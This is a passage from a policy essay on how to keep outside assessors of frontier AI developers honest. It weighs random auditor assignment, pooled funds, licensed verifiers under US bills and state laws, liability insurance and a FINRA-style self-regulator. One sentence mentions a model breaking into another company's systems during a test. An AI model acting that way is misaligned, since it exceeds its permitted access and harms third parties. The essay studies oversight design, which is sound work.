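With random assignment, the auditor may still lose the client next year, but the report doesn't affect the odds, so honesty no longer costs the auditor future fees. In the first row, the chance of exposure has to exceed 15 per cent before honesty is more profitable, whereas under random assignment any chance at all is enough.

Central payment alone has much less effect. If a pool pays the auditor but the client still chooses who gets the work, *p* stays at one half and lying is still profitable.

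Random assignment also does not stop an auditor from doing careless work. Suppose proper testing costs $200,000 more than copying the company's own figures, and a careless report carries the same $10 million penalty as a false one. At a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the expected penalty for copying is $500,000, so the auditor does the tests. At 1 per cent it is $100,000, and the auditor copies. Gujarat's repeat checks and accuracy pay dealt with this problem, so the parts of the package probably depended on each other, though the experiment cannot prove it.

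### Random assignment by law in Italy and India

Italy changed how municipal auditors are chosen but not the rules on their pay. Municipalities must have their budgets audited. Until 2012, the local council, where the mayor always has a majority, appointed the auditors for three years and could renew them once. A law of August 2011 replaced this with a computerised draw from a public list. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied 5,603 municipalities between 2007 and 2015. Each town switched when its auditor's term expired, so she could compare early switchers with towns still waiting.

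After the switch, towns increased their net budget surplus by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent. They collected over 20 per cent more property tax, mainly by taxing property that had previously escaped taxation, and did not cut spending. National rules kept the auditors' pay within narrow limits before and after the reform, so a change in pay cannot explain these results. The results are indirect evidence, however, because Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not whether the auditors' reports were true.

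Under the old system, a council could dismiss an auditor only by proving a breach of duty or a culpable failure to act, but it could decline to renew the auditor's term. Before the reform, 57 per cent of auditors got a second term. The draw had a stronger effect in towns where the last auditor chosen by the council was in a first term and could still hope for another. This fits the calculation above, in which an auditor with no future work to lose has less reason to lie. Vannutelli calls this evidence suggestive. Besides removing the hope of renewal, the draw brought in almost 14,000 new auditors and cut local ties, and the improvement came mostly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

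The mayors of large towns did not give up. In December 2019, they regained the right to choose the head of the audit committee.

Gujarat extended its reform to the whole state in 2015, using software that assigns auditors so that neither they nor the regulator can influence the match. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also requires random assignment in its national rules, but the tasks those rules list for auditors include audits assigned by a plant's owner. Mongabay India reports that industries can hire auditors to check their own compliance. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, so they do not guarantee payment from a pool. Even auditors who are independent of industry may not be independent of the state, because the government can revoke the mandate of the agency that certifies them before its term ends, and a government official's report prevails over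 an auditor's when the two disagree.

Even when auditors report honestly, someone has to act on their findings. India's state pollution boards had 5,671 of their 11,562 posts vacant in early 2025, and Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chair of one of the boards, told Mongabay India that it would still be up to the authorities to act on any violations auditors found.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy trader Enron until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. CNNMoney (2002) reported that Enron paid Andersen $52 million in auditing and consulting fees in one year, and the Los Angeles Times (2002) put the consulting part at $27 million. Andersen's partners reviewed the account in February 2001 and decided to keep it. A primary consideration was the $100 million in fees that Enron might bring, according to an email about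 the decision described by CNNMoney (2002).

Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, argued that the firm could not have depended on Enron, which brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue. This shows a weakness in the limits on client revenue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, because a cap of 10 or 15 per cent would not have stopped Andersen from auditing Enron. Andersen could have survived losing Enron as a client, but the partners who did the audit spent most of their time on the account and had far more to lose.

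Enron also had some say over who at Andersen worked on its accounts. Carl Bass, a partner who advised the audit team, objected to several of Enron's practices, including its wish to book a $50 million gain on a deal with the video rental chain Blockbuster. Andersen then took him off the account. According to Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*, an Andersen executive had written in a note, "Client sees need to replace Carl". The Los Angeles Times' *Partner Denies Orders to Shred* confirms that Enron officials had pushed for his removal. OpenAI approves individual members of its assessors' teams, which could allow similar pressure.

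Andersen stopped auditing listed companies in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later, when little of the firm remained. In the calculation, *L* was everything Andersen had, but that did not deter the people on the Enron account. Perhaps they thought they were unlikely to be caught, or expected others to bear most of the loss.

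Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The Act bars audit firms from selling many consulting services, such as bookkeeping and financial system design, to the companies they audit. The ban reduces the fees at stake. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the company's management, must hire, pay and oversee the auditor. Under the White House Accord, the board committee receives the auditor's reports but has no such duty.

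The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Its inspections make poor audits more likely to be exposed. Listed companies pay for the Board through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints its members. A company therefore cannot punish the Board by withholding money or refusing to renew a contract.

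The company still picks and pays its auditor, and may keep the same firm for decades. Partner rotation limits how long an individual partner can depend on a client, but not how long the firm can. Vannutelli attributes the limited effect of the American rotation rules to the small number of large audit firms, though she describes the rules as requiring companies to change audit firms, when the Act requires only that the partners rotate.

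### Credit ratings and the Franken amendment

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, this arrangement worked especially badly for structured finance products, which banks made by pooling mortgages or other loans and selling claims on the payments. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous one. A few banks also supplied much of the agencies' business, so an agency that upset one of them risked losing many deals. Many products with top ratings then turned out to be nearly worthless.

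In 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board under the SEC assign a credit rating agency to give each structured finance product its first rating. The Senate approved the proposal, but the final Dodd-Frank Act, that year's financial reform law, weakened it. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC first had to study the conflict of interest and whether an assignment system was feasible. It then had to set up such a system unless it determined that an alternative would better serve investors and the public.

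The study was due within two years and arrived in December 2012, about five months late. SEC staff wrote the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), and the commissioners expressed no view on it. According to Orrick, a law firm, the staff discussed an assignment system, changes to an existing rule that helps agencies rate products without being hired to do so, and other ways of paying agencies. The staff chose none of these options and recommended a roundtable. The SEC held it in May 2013 but never wrote an assignment rule, although the provision was still in the United States Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020).

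Opponents reasonably argued that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement, that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work might have less reason to compete on quality, and that someone would have to decide which agencies were good enough to receive assignments. But the way Congress wrote the law also explains much of the outcome, because it gave the SEC a deadline for the study and none for the rule. The SEC could therefore let the reform lapse without ever rejecting it. A legislature that wants an outside body to assign AI assessors should put the assignment system and its starting date in the statute.

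### Few assessors, few clients and nothing to measure against

Italy could draw auditors at random from a profession of more than 150,000 registered accountants, but perhaps only a handful of organisations could examine how a frontier model behaves during training. Those organisations also specialise, and OpenAI gave its four assessors different subjects. If only one organisation is qualified for a subject, a random draw will always pick it.

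Rotation has a similar drawback. A new team needs months to learn a developer's systems, and if three organisations take turns, the first soon returns. In a later abstract of the Italian study, Vannutelli reports that the benefits of random assignment grew with the auditor's expertise, and suggests that there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and having enough information.

Honesty also costs an assessor more because there are few developers. Suppose the assessor in the calculation works for three developers, and a critical report on one gives each of the other two a 20 per cent chance of leaving too. This adds 2 × 0.2 × 6 × $500,000, or $1.2 million, and raises the cost of honesty to $2.7 million. Random assignment would remove the whole $2.7 million if all developers had to take part. In a voluntary scheme, developers can stop inviting assessors, a risk that METR and Redwood weighed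 when they drafted their Hugging Face report.

The repeat check is the hardest part of the Gujarat package to copy for AI. A technician can test the same chimney a few days after the auditor and compare the two readings. Credit ratings are harder to check, but after some years investors know which borrowers defaulted. An assessor who writes that a model poses little risk of catastrophe may never be proved wrong, because a real danger may not lead to a disaster. The chance of exposure could be close to zero, and then even a randomly assigned assessor would have little financial reason to work carefully.

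Other statements in an AI assessment are easier to check. A second team can rerun a test to see whether the score is roughly the same, or check the logs to see whether a monitoring system was on. For such claims, a regulator or a fund could let the developer keep a specialist assessor it knows and send a second team, without notice, to repeat a random sample of the work. The second row of the table shows that this can leave assessors better off reporting honestly, even when the client chooses them. This approach would need fewer experts than assigning every assessment at random, though developers would have to let the second team in.

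Pay for accuracy should also be limited to these claims. If a fund paid assessors for agreeing with a second team about the overall level of risk, they would learn to predict that team's answer. An assessor who noticed something everyone else missed would lose money by reporting it.

### A pooled fund for AI assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million.

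An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set criteria for assessors and keep a list of approved methods. Assessors would rotate to another company after a set period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie accept that funding is not enough without proper access and rules for the profession.

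The plan's main strength is that it takes the choice of assessor, as well as the payment, out of the developer's hands. Funding may be the easiest part, since even the smallest contribution, $10 million, would buy 16 to 33 basic audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. However, capital spending is a questionable basis for the charge, because a developer that rents computing power from a cloud company may own few data centres.

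The developers could regain some influence over who reviews them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, should bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. If the Forum also chose the non-profit or its board, the companies under review would be choosing the people who choose the reviewers. Koivula and Tlaie leave open who would appoint the board and who could dismiss it.

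Assessors would also have a reason to please the fund's managers. If the fund paid for most of the work in the field, an assessor that annoyed them would have few other clients. The managers would know that a large contributor could stop paying. Choosing at random among the assessors qualified for each subject would reduce the managers' discretion, but Koivula and Tlaie do not call for this.

The plan also does not identify who would impose the sanctions for retaliation. A voluntary fund could expel a company, but that would free the company from both the payments and the assessments. A compulsory charge, like the one that funds the accounting oversight board, would prevent this but would require a law. That law would also have to give the fund's assessors a right of access to developers that had not invited them.

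## Licensed private verifiers in American bills and state laws

Unlike a voluntary fund, a law can force a developer to admit assessors. In 2026, Illinois, Connecticut and California passed laws on outside review of AI, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill. All of them leave the reviewing to private organisations, but only some require developers to accept review. Most call the reviewer an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to check whether developers meet set safety outcomes.

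### The model and its advocates

In outline, the model has five steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a limit on acceptable risk, and leaves the methods open.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence and explain how they would measure that outcome.
3. A developer hires one of the licensed organisations, which examines its models and safeguards.
4. The review discharges a legal duty, or a favourable result gives the developer an advantage, for instance in a lawsuit.
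5. The government withdraws the licence of a verifier that does the job badly.

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that criticises the licensed-verifier model, credits the model to three sources. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold to safety standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued for a version he calls "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

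Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance fall behind as the technology changes. They say private verifiers work closer to the technology and that competition should push them to improve their methods. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that companies can't be trusted to evaluate themselves, so different parties should build the system, test it and set the standard. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations.

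The advocates disagree on whether verification should be mandatory. Hadfield's version requires developers to pay for oversight, while Fathom's lets them opt in to earn a trusted signal and some legal clarity. If verification is optional, a client of a strict verifier can switch to a more lenient one or go without.

Fathom also says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among those coming to support independent verification, though it accepts that deciding what form verification should take is harder. A developer can support independent verification and still want to choose the verifier. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, chose their embedded evaluators themselves.

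### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would create two kinds of review. A developer that had taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years would have to hire a third party, which needs no licence, to check every year whether it follows its own published safety framework. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. This second review could find a framework too weak even if the developer follows it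 fully.

Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model passes. The vague standard leaves room for new methods, as advocates of licensed verifiers want, but it also makes a lenient judgment hard to expose.

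An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, which should exclude a verifier controlled by its client's rival. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard does not expressly exclude such a verifier. Regulations due within 180 days of enactment would set the detailed conflict-of-interest rules, which must require IVOs to report their funding and examine their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill itself sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how much of an IVO's revenue may come from one client.

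An IVO would have much stronger rights than today's embedded evaluators. The developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, systems and employees, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so the developer could not soften it first. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days.

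The developer would publish a redacted version. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was excessive, the Under Secretary would review it with access to the full text. METR can complain in public about Anthropic's redactions, but no outside official can rule on them.

An IVO could recommend changes but could not order them. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the IVO would then say whether it thought that was adequate. The penalties in this part of the bill apply to a developer that fails to respond, not to one that rejects the advice, although the Under Secretary's regulations could be stricter. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development,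 release or internal use. The bill goes further than the White House Accord because it would let somebody outside the company stop a release.

The bill is weaker on the relationship between the developer and its verifier. The developer selects the IVO. The bill forbids tying the yearly compliance auditor's pay to its findings, but the section on IVOs does not address fees. That section also does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a critical report. The developer would need to find another licensed IVO, which would be easy in the competitive market Fathom hopes for.

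The starting date is another weakness. The duty to retain an IVO would begin no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on a client. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing regulations but none for the first licence. A reluctant administration could therefore delay the scheme by licensing no one, much as the SEC let the assignment of credit ratings lapse.

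### Illinois and Connecticut

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. California and New York already had laws on frontier developers, but these only required companies to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

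The Illinois auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act has nearly identical rules for its yearly compliance audit. Under both sets of rules, a developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

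Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot with no more than five independent verification organizations (IVOs) from July 2027 to June 2030. Verification is voluntary for developers.

The Connecticut pilot departs from the model at the first step, because the applicant rather than the state proposes which risks it will verify, what level of each is acceptable, and which measurements and targets will show whether an AI model stays within that level. The department then approves the applicant and sets the scope and minimum standards in a memorandum of understanding. This makes sense for a department with little expertise in AI. But if an IVO proposes an easy target and the department lacks the knowledge to object, the same organisation will both set the standard and do the testing, two roles Fathom wanted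 to separate.

A verified developer gets a modest advantage in court. If a private party sues over an injury or property damage, the developer may present evidence that its model had been verified against that kind of harm. It cannot use this evidence against the state's attorney general or any state agency, and it loses the advantage if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The last condition gives a Connecticut IVO some leverage, but only over developers that value the evidence enough to comply.

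The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it begins. That is enough time to find out whether developers took part, but probably not whether verification prevented harm.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 became law in 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a news organisation's copy of the legislative record, shows that the Secretary of State chaptered it on 9 September as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes, the last step in making a Californian bill law. CIO Dive also reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. LawAI describes it as a bill that would have shielded developers from liability, and incorrectly says that it failed in the 2026 session.

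The liability shield did not become law. In an early version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators then weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome.

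The law also does not require anyone to hire an IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may know best which tests are meaningful, but their employers will also be the IVOs' clients. The law does not specify how many seats each group gets.

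Newsom signed a companion law at the same time. Under CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, from January 2029, without joining a public register of AI auditors. The register is open to any auditor that supplies the required information and pays a fee, so it is easier to join than a licensing scheme. But the rules for those on it are more specific than anything in the FRONTIER Act:

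- An auditor may not assess a system or control that it materially helped to design, develop or operate.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the developer while working on its audit.
- An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting violations to the authorities, or punish them for it.

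In the 2026 cases, these rules would have barred a METR evaluator from discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and barred Goodfire from auditing training runs that it had helped to debug. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this, so an auditor can apply for a job with the developer days after signing a favourable report. Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they follow those of their own profession.

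The table sets out how the laws and the federal bill treat the relationship between developer and verifier.

| Text | Who selects and pays | Conflict-of-interest rules | Grounds for losing the licence or registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | The developer selects; no rule on payment | Independence from the AI industry; details left to regulations | Misleading plan or failure to follow it; lost independence; obsolete methods; failure of verified models; breach of duties |
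| Illinois SB 315 | The developer selects and may pay | No financial interest either way; pay not tied to results | Not a licensing scheme |
| Connecticut pilot | The developer selects; no rule on payment | The applicant submits its own policies | Ineffective or misleading verification; breach of the memorandum; lack of independence; harm that reveals faulty methods; the public interest |
| California SB 813 | The developer selects and may pay market rates | No dependence on the developer; pay not tied to results | Procedures must consider poor standards, false statements, conflicts, bad records, doubtful integrity and lapses in cybersecurity |
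| California AB 1405 | The developer selects and may pay | The rules listed above | Any violation, after notice and a chance to correct or contest it |

None of these bills and laws has the government assign the verifier or choose it at random, and none stops the developer from paying the verifier directly. Auditors in Gujarat began reporting honestly under a system that included both safeguards.

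Under the federal bill and in Connecticut, a verifier can lose its licence because a model it approved turned out to be unsafe, which gives some support to Freedman's hope that verifiers will answer for real-world outcomes. California's list concerns how the IVO works and behaves, so an IVO that followed its procedures carefully but approved a dangerous model might keep its designation.

### Competing to be lenient

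LawAI accepts much of the case for private verifiers but sees a design flaw in these schemes. Developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them, giving the IVOs a financial reason to be lenient.

The advocates rely on competition to keep verification rigorous. But verifiers compete for business from developers, who may not want a thorough review. A verifier can attract them with better tests, faster work and fewer interruptions, which help everyone. It can also attract them by interpreting "acceptable" more loosely. Investment banks shopped for lenient credit ratings before 2008, even though the rating agencies had reputations to protect.

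The FRONTIER Act makes the problem worse by generally barring people who suffer losses in a catastrophe caused by a model from suing the licensed IVO that assessed it. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only a home or business could not sue, even if the IVO had lied.

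Without the immunity, a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small non-profit, and the best evaluators might refuse the work. But immunity also reduces what an auditor stands to lose if someone exposes a false report (*L* in the earlier calculation). A cap on damages, or immunity only for IVOs that had not been negligent, would protect careful verifiers with less harm to everyone else.

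### Licence withdrawal and repeat checks

The main reply to LawAI is that an IVO must satisfy its licensor as well as its client, because it would lose its business if it lost its licence.

This threat is stronger when the verifier has more clients. Suppose the auditor in the earlier calculation, for whom honesty costs $1.5 million on average, is an IVO with three such clients. If it lost its licence, it would lose all three contracts, worth $9 million in total. An IVO that cared only about money would report honestly if it had more than a one-in-six chance of losing its licence over a false report. If it had only one client, it would lose a single $3 million contract, so the chance would have to exceed one in two. Few developers would meet the bill's highest threshold, so some IVOs might well have only one client.

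The FRONTIER Act does give verifiers one good reason to report weaknesses. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But IVOs could also respond by listing every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make it hard for officials to find the important ones.

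The Under Secretary may also be reluctant to revoke a licence, and may prefer to issue a warning. If only two or three IVOs can do the work, revoking one licence would leave some developers without a verifier and the rest with less choice. But some grounds for revocation are broad enough for an official to use against an IVO whose findings are unwelcome. The federal bill requires revocation if new technology has made an IVO's methods obsolete, which will often be arguable in AI. Connecticut's commissioner can revoke approval simply because an IVO's participation is no longer in the public interest. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on licences, which would offer some protection if the Under Secretary had to publish and answer their advice.

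The threat of losing a licence also works only if someone discovers bad work. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could demand the evidence behind any report and order a further assessment to reproduce its findings. These powers resemble the repeat checks in Gujarat and may be the bill's best answer to LawAI. But the Under Secretary may order the developer to obtain the new assessment, and the bill does not require a different IVO or prevent the developer from choosing which IVO does it. The government should choose the second verifier, because otherwise the developer could have the same friendly IVO check its own earlier assessment.

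The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on the market for IVOs and on how independent they are from the AI industry. Its reports could reveal, for example, that one developer supplied most of a verifier's income. The office could recommend changes but not discipline anyone.

Repeat checks can settle facts, but they are much less useful for the IVO's main task, judging whether a model's benefits outweigh a risk of catastrophe. If a second IVO disagreed, the Under Secretary would not know which one was wrong.

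A simpler reform would leave the licensing scheme as it is and have the Under Secretary assign a licensed IVO to each developer, at random where several are qualified. The developer could still pay, at a fixed rate. Verifiers could no longer win clients by being lenient, and they would still have to improve their methods to keep their licences. But developers could not reward better verifiers with more work, and such rewards are part of what Hadfield and Fathom want from a market.

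### Compulsory insurance

LawAI instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would then have its own capital at stake when it assessed a developer's risk.

Suppose a policy covers $1 billion in damages, and the true chance of a catastrophe that uses up the whole amount is 1 per cent a year. The insurer must charge at least $10 million a year to break even. A rival that estimates the chance at 0.1 per cent can offer the same policy for $1 million, but it will lose $9 million a year on average. An IVO that made the same mistake would collect its fee and, under the FRONTIER Act, probably face no lawsuit. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose money.

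An insurer would also have reason to keep monitoring a developer after selling it a policy. It could require better safeguards as a condition of coverage or charge less to a developer that adopted them.

Nobody knows the true chance of a catastrophe. Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, while an insurer of frontier models would have almost no catastrophes to learn from. If the cheap insurer's estimate of 0.1 per cent a year is right, it has a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, but it still has a 90 per cent chance if the true figure is 1 per cent. Its shareholders would therefore learn very little from a decade without a disaster about whether it had priced the risk correctly, and the managers who sold the policy might have left before anyone found out.

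Insurers also lose only what the policy covers. A disaster that did $100 billion in damage would cost the insurer in this example no more than one that did $1 billion, so the premium would not reflect the difference. The FRONTIER Act counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, which is the limit of this policy. A much larger policy would reduce the problem, but insurers might not be willing to sell one for a risk they could not measure.

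Liability insurance also covers only harm for which a court would hold the developer responsible. If the law protected developers from most claims, as early versions of SB 813 might have, insurers would pay out little and have little reason to inspect developers. LawAI's proposal therefore depends on liability rules that make developers pay for the harm they cause.

These objections are weaker for smaller and more frequent harms, such as a model breaking into another company's systems during a test. Insurance claims for these harms could give insurers real data within a few years. For catastrophes, insurance would probably work better alongside licensed verifiers than in place of them. A law could require each developer to carry insurance and let the insurer choose the IVO. The insurer would then lose money, up to the policy limit, if the verifier it chose missed something.

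## A self-regulatory body with a mixed board: the FINRA model

American brokerages must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which inspects them, so they cannot choose a more lenient examiner. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Brokerages fund FINRA and elect part of its board, so they influence it as a group rather than individually. In 2026 Google, the head of its AI laboratory and, reportedly, the US Treasury Secretary backed a similar body for AI developers.

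### Who governs FINRA

FINRA's rules have the force of law for its members, but the SEC supervises FINRA and can change or delete its rules. A brokerage that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing.

FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members, according to its *Election Notice* (April 2026). The chief executive holds one seat and industry governors hold ten. Public governors, who may have no material business relationship with a member of the industry, hold the rest, currently 12. FINRA reserves seven of the industry seats by firm size: three for small firms, one for mid-sized firms and three for large ones. Firms vote only within their own size class, so neither the biggest brokerages nor the many small ones can win all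 seven. Governors serve three-year terms and may serve no more than two in a row.

The public has no say in who the public governors are. FINRA explains that a committee of the board nominates them and the board appoints them. The industry governors therefore help choose the people who are supposed to outvote them. The chair also comes from the industry. He is the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James, according to Randall (2026) in *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*.

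Critics disagree about whether the industry has too much influence or too little. The Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* argues that FINRA is no longer a true self-regulator, since public governors outnumber the industry's. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, warns in its *FINRA Governance Review* that FINRA could behave like a cartel if its public governors are not independent enough. In April 2026, PIABA's *FINRA One Pager* asked Congress to require a smaller board with a public majority that the board itself does not appoint. Heritage is right about the seat count, but PIABA identifies the more serious weakness, because a public majority protects investors only if whoever picks the public governors chooses people willing to vote against the industry.

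### The 1996 order and the proposal to undo it

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), regulated brokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Some of its members were Nasdaq market makers, which are firms that continually offer to buy and sell shares. A select committee reviewed NASD's structure in 1995. FINRA's *Notice To Members 95-84* shows that the committee rejected the claim that market makers controlled NASD, but found that NASD's governance had not kept up with the growth of the market.

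The SEC took a harsher view in August 1996. It found that NASD had failed to investigate and enforce some of its rules properly, and that market makers had undue influence over its regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). NASD accepted 14 undertakings to settle the case. The public majority grew out of one that required substantial public and non-industry representation in its governance. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

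FINRA wants to give the industry back its majority on the board, according to Bureaucracy Times, a small news site that cites FINRA's filing of 2 November 2026 and an accompanying fact sheet. The new board would have 13 to 20 members, including the chief executive, and industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two (seven to five on the smallest board, ten to nine on the largest). Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six. The audit committee would keep its public majority, but the industry could hold a majority on the nominating committee, which proposes the public governors.

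FINRA argues that circumstances have changed since 1996. NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, so FINRA, its successor, no longer has a stock market to protect. Professional staff decide whom to punish, and no member firm takes part in judging cases. The sale removed one conflict of interest, but brokerages still have reasons to want weak rules, and the board still approves the rules that the staff enforce.

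The SEC has not yet approved the change. It would also decide FINRA's separate application for relief from the 1996 undertaking on board composition, so a single agency can remove a safeguard that it imposed after a scandal. If Congress creates an AI version of FINRA, it should write the balance of the board into the statute, because "the FINRA model" may soon mean a board with an industry majority.

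### The proposals to copy it for AI

Thomas, a law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, first proposed a supervised SRO for AI in April 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the idea in June and called it a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He wanted independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. He said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped the body would be running "before year-end".

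Days later, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The administration had recently used export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and had pressed OpenAI to change a model before releasing it. Both companies called these moves excessive, and they could expect more predictable treatment under an SRO.

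| Proposal | Board | Who pays | Supervisor | Control over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Independent directors and industry representatives, in unstated numbers | Industry | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Developers attest that they followed their own safety frameworks; audits against common standards come later |
| Hassabis | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Industry | The federal government | Voluntary testing up to 30 days before release, later a condition of release in the US |
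| Bessent plan | Not public | Unclear | The SEC | Unclear |
| Thomas | Elected industry governors and a slightly larger number of independents | A levy on computing providers | A new agency in the Commerce Department | Models must pass safety evaluations before deployment |

Google's plan would give auditors little independence at first. Until common standards exist, developers could hire their own auditors to check each year whether the developers had followed their own frameworks. The auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, and the developer could respond to their findings before the report was finalised. The report would then go confidentially to the FARO. METR already has better terms at Anthropic, where it can look for evidence itself and publish what it finds.

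The plan also limits the body's reviews to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, leaving most other harms to existing law or separate rules. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is thereby helping to define what counts as an AI problem. There are good reasons to start with the gravest risks, but a company has less need to influence its reviewer's findings if it can shape what the reviewer examines.

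Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised Hassabis's plan, as did Microsoft's chief executive. Amodei instead preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

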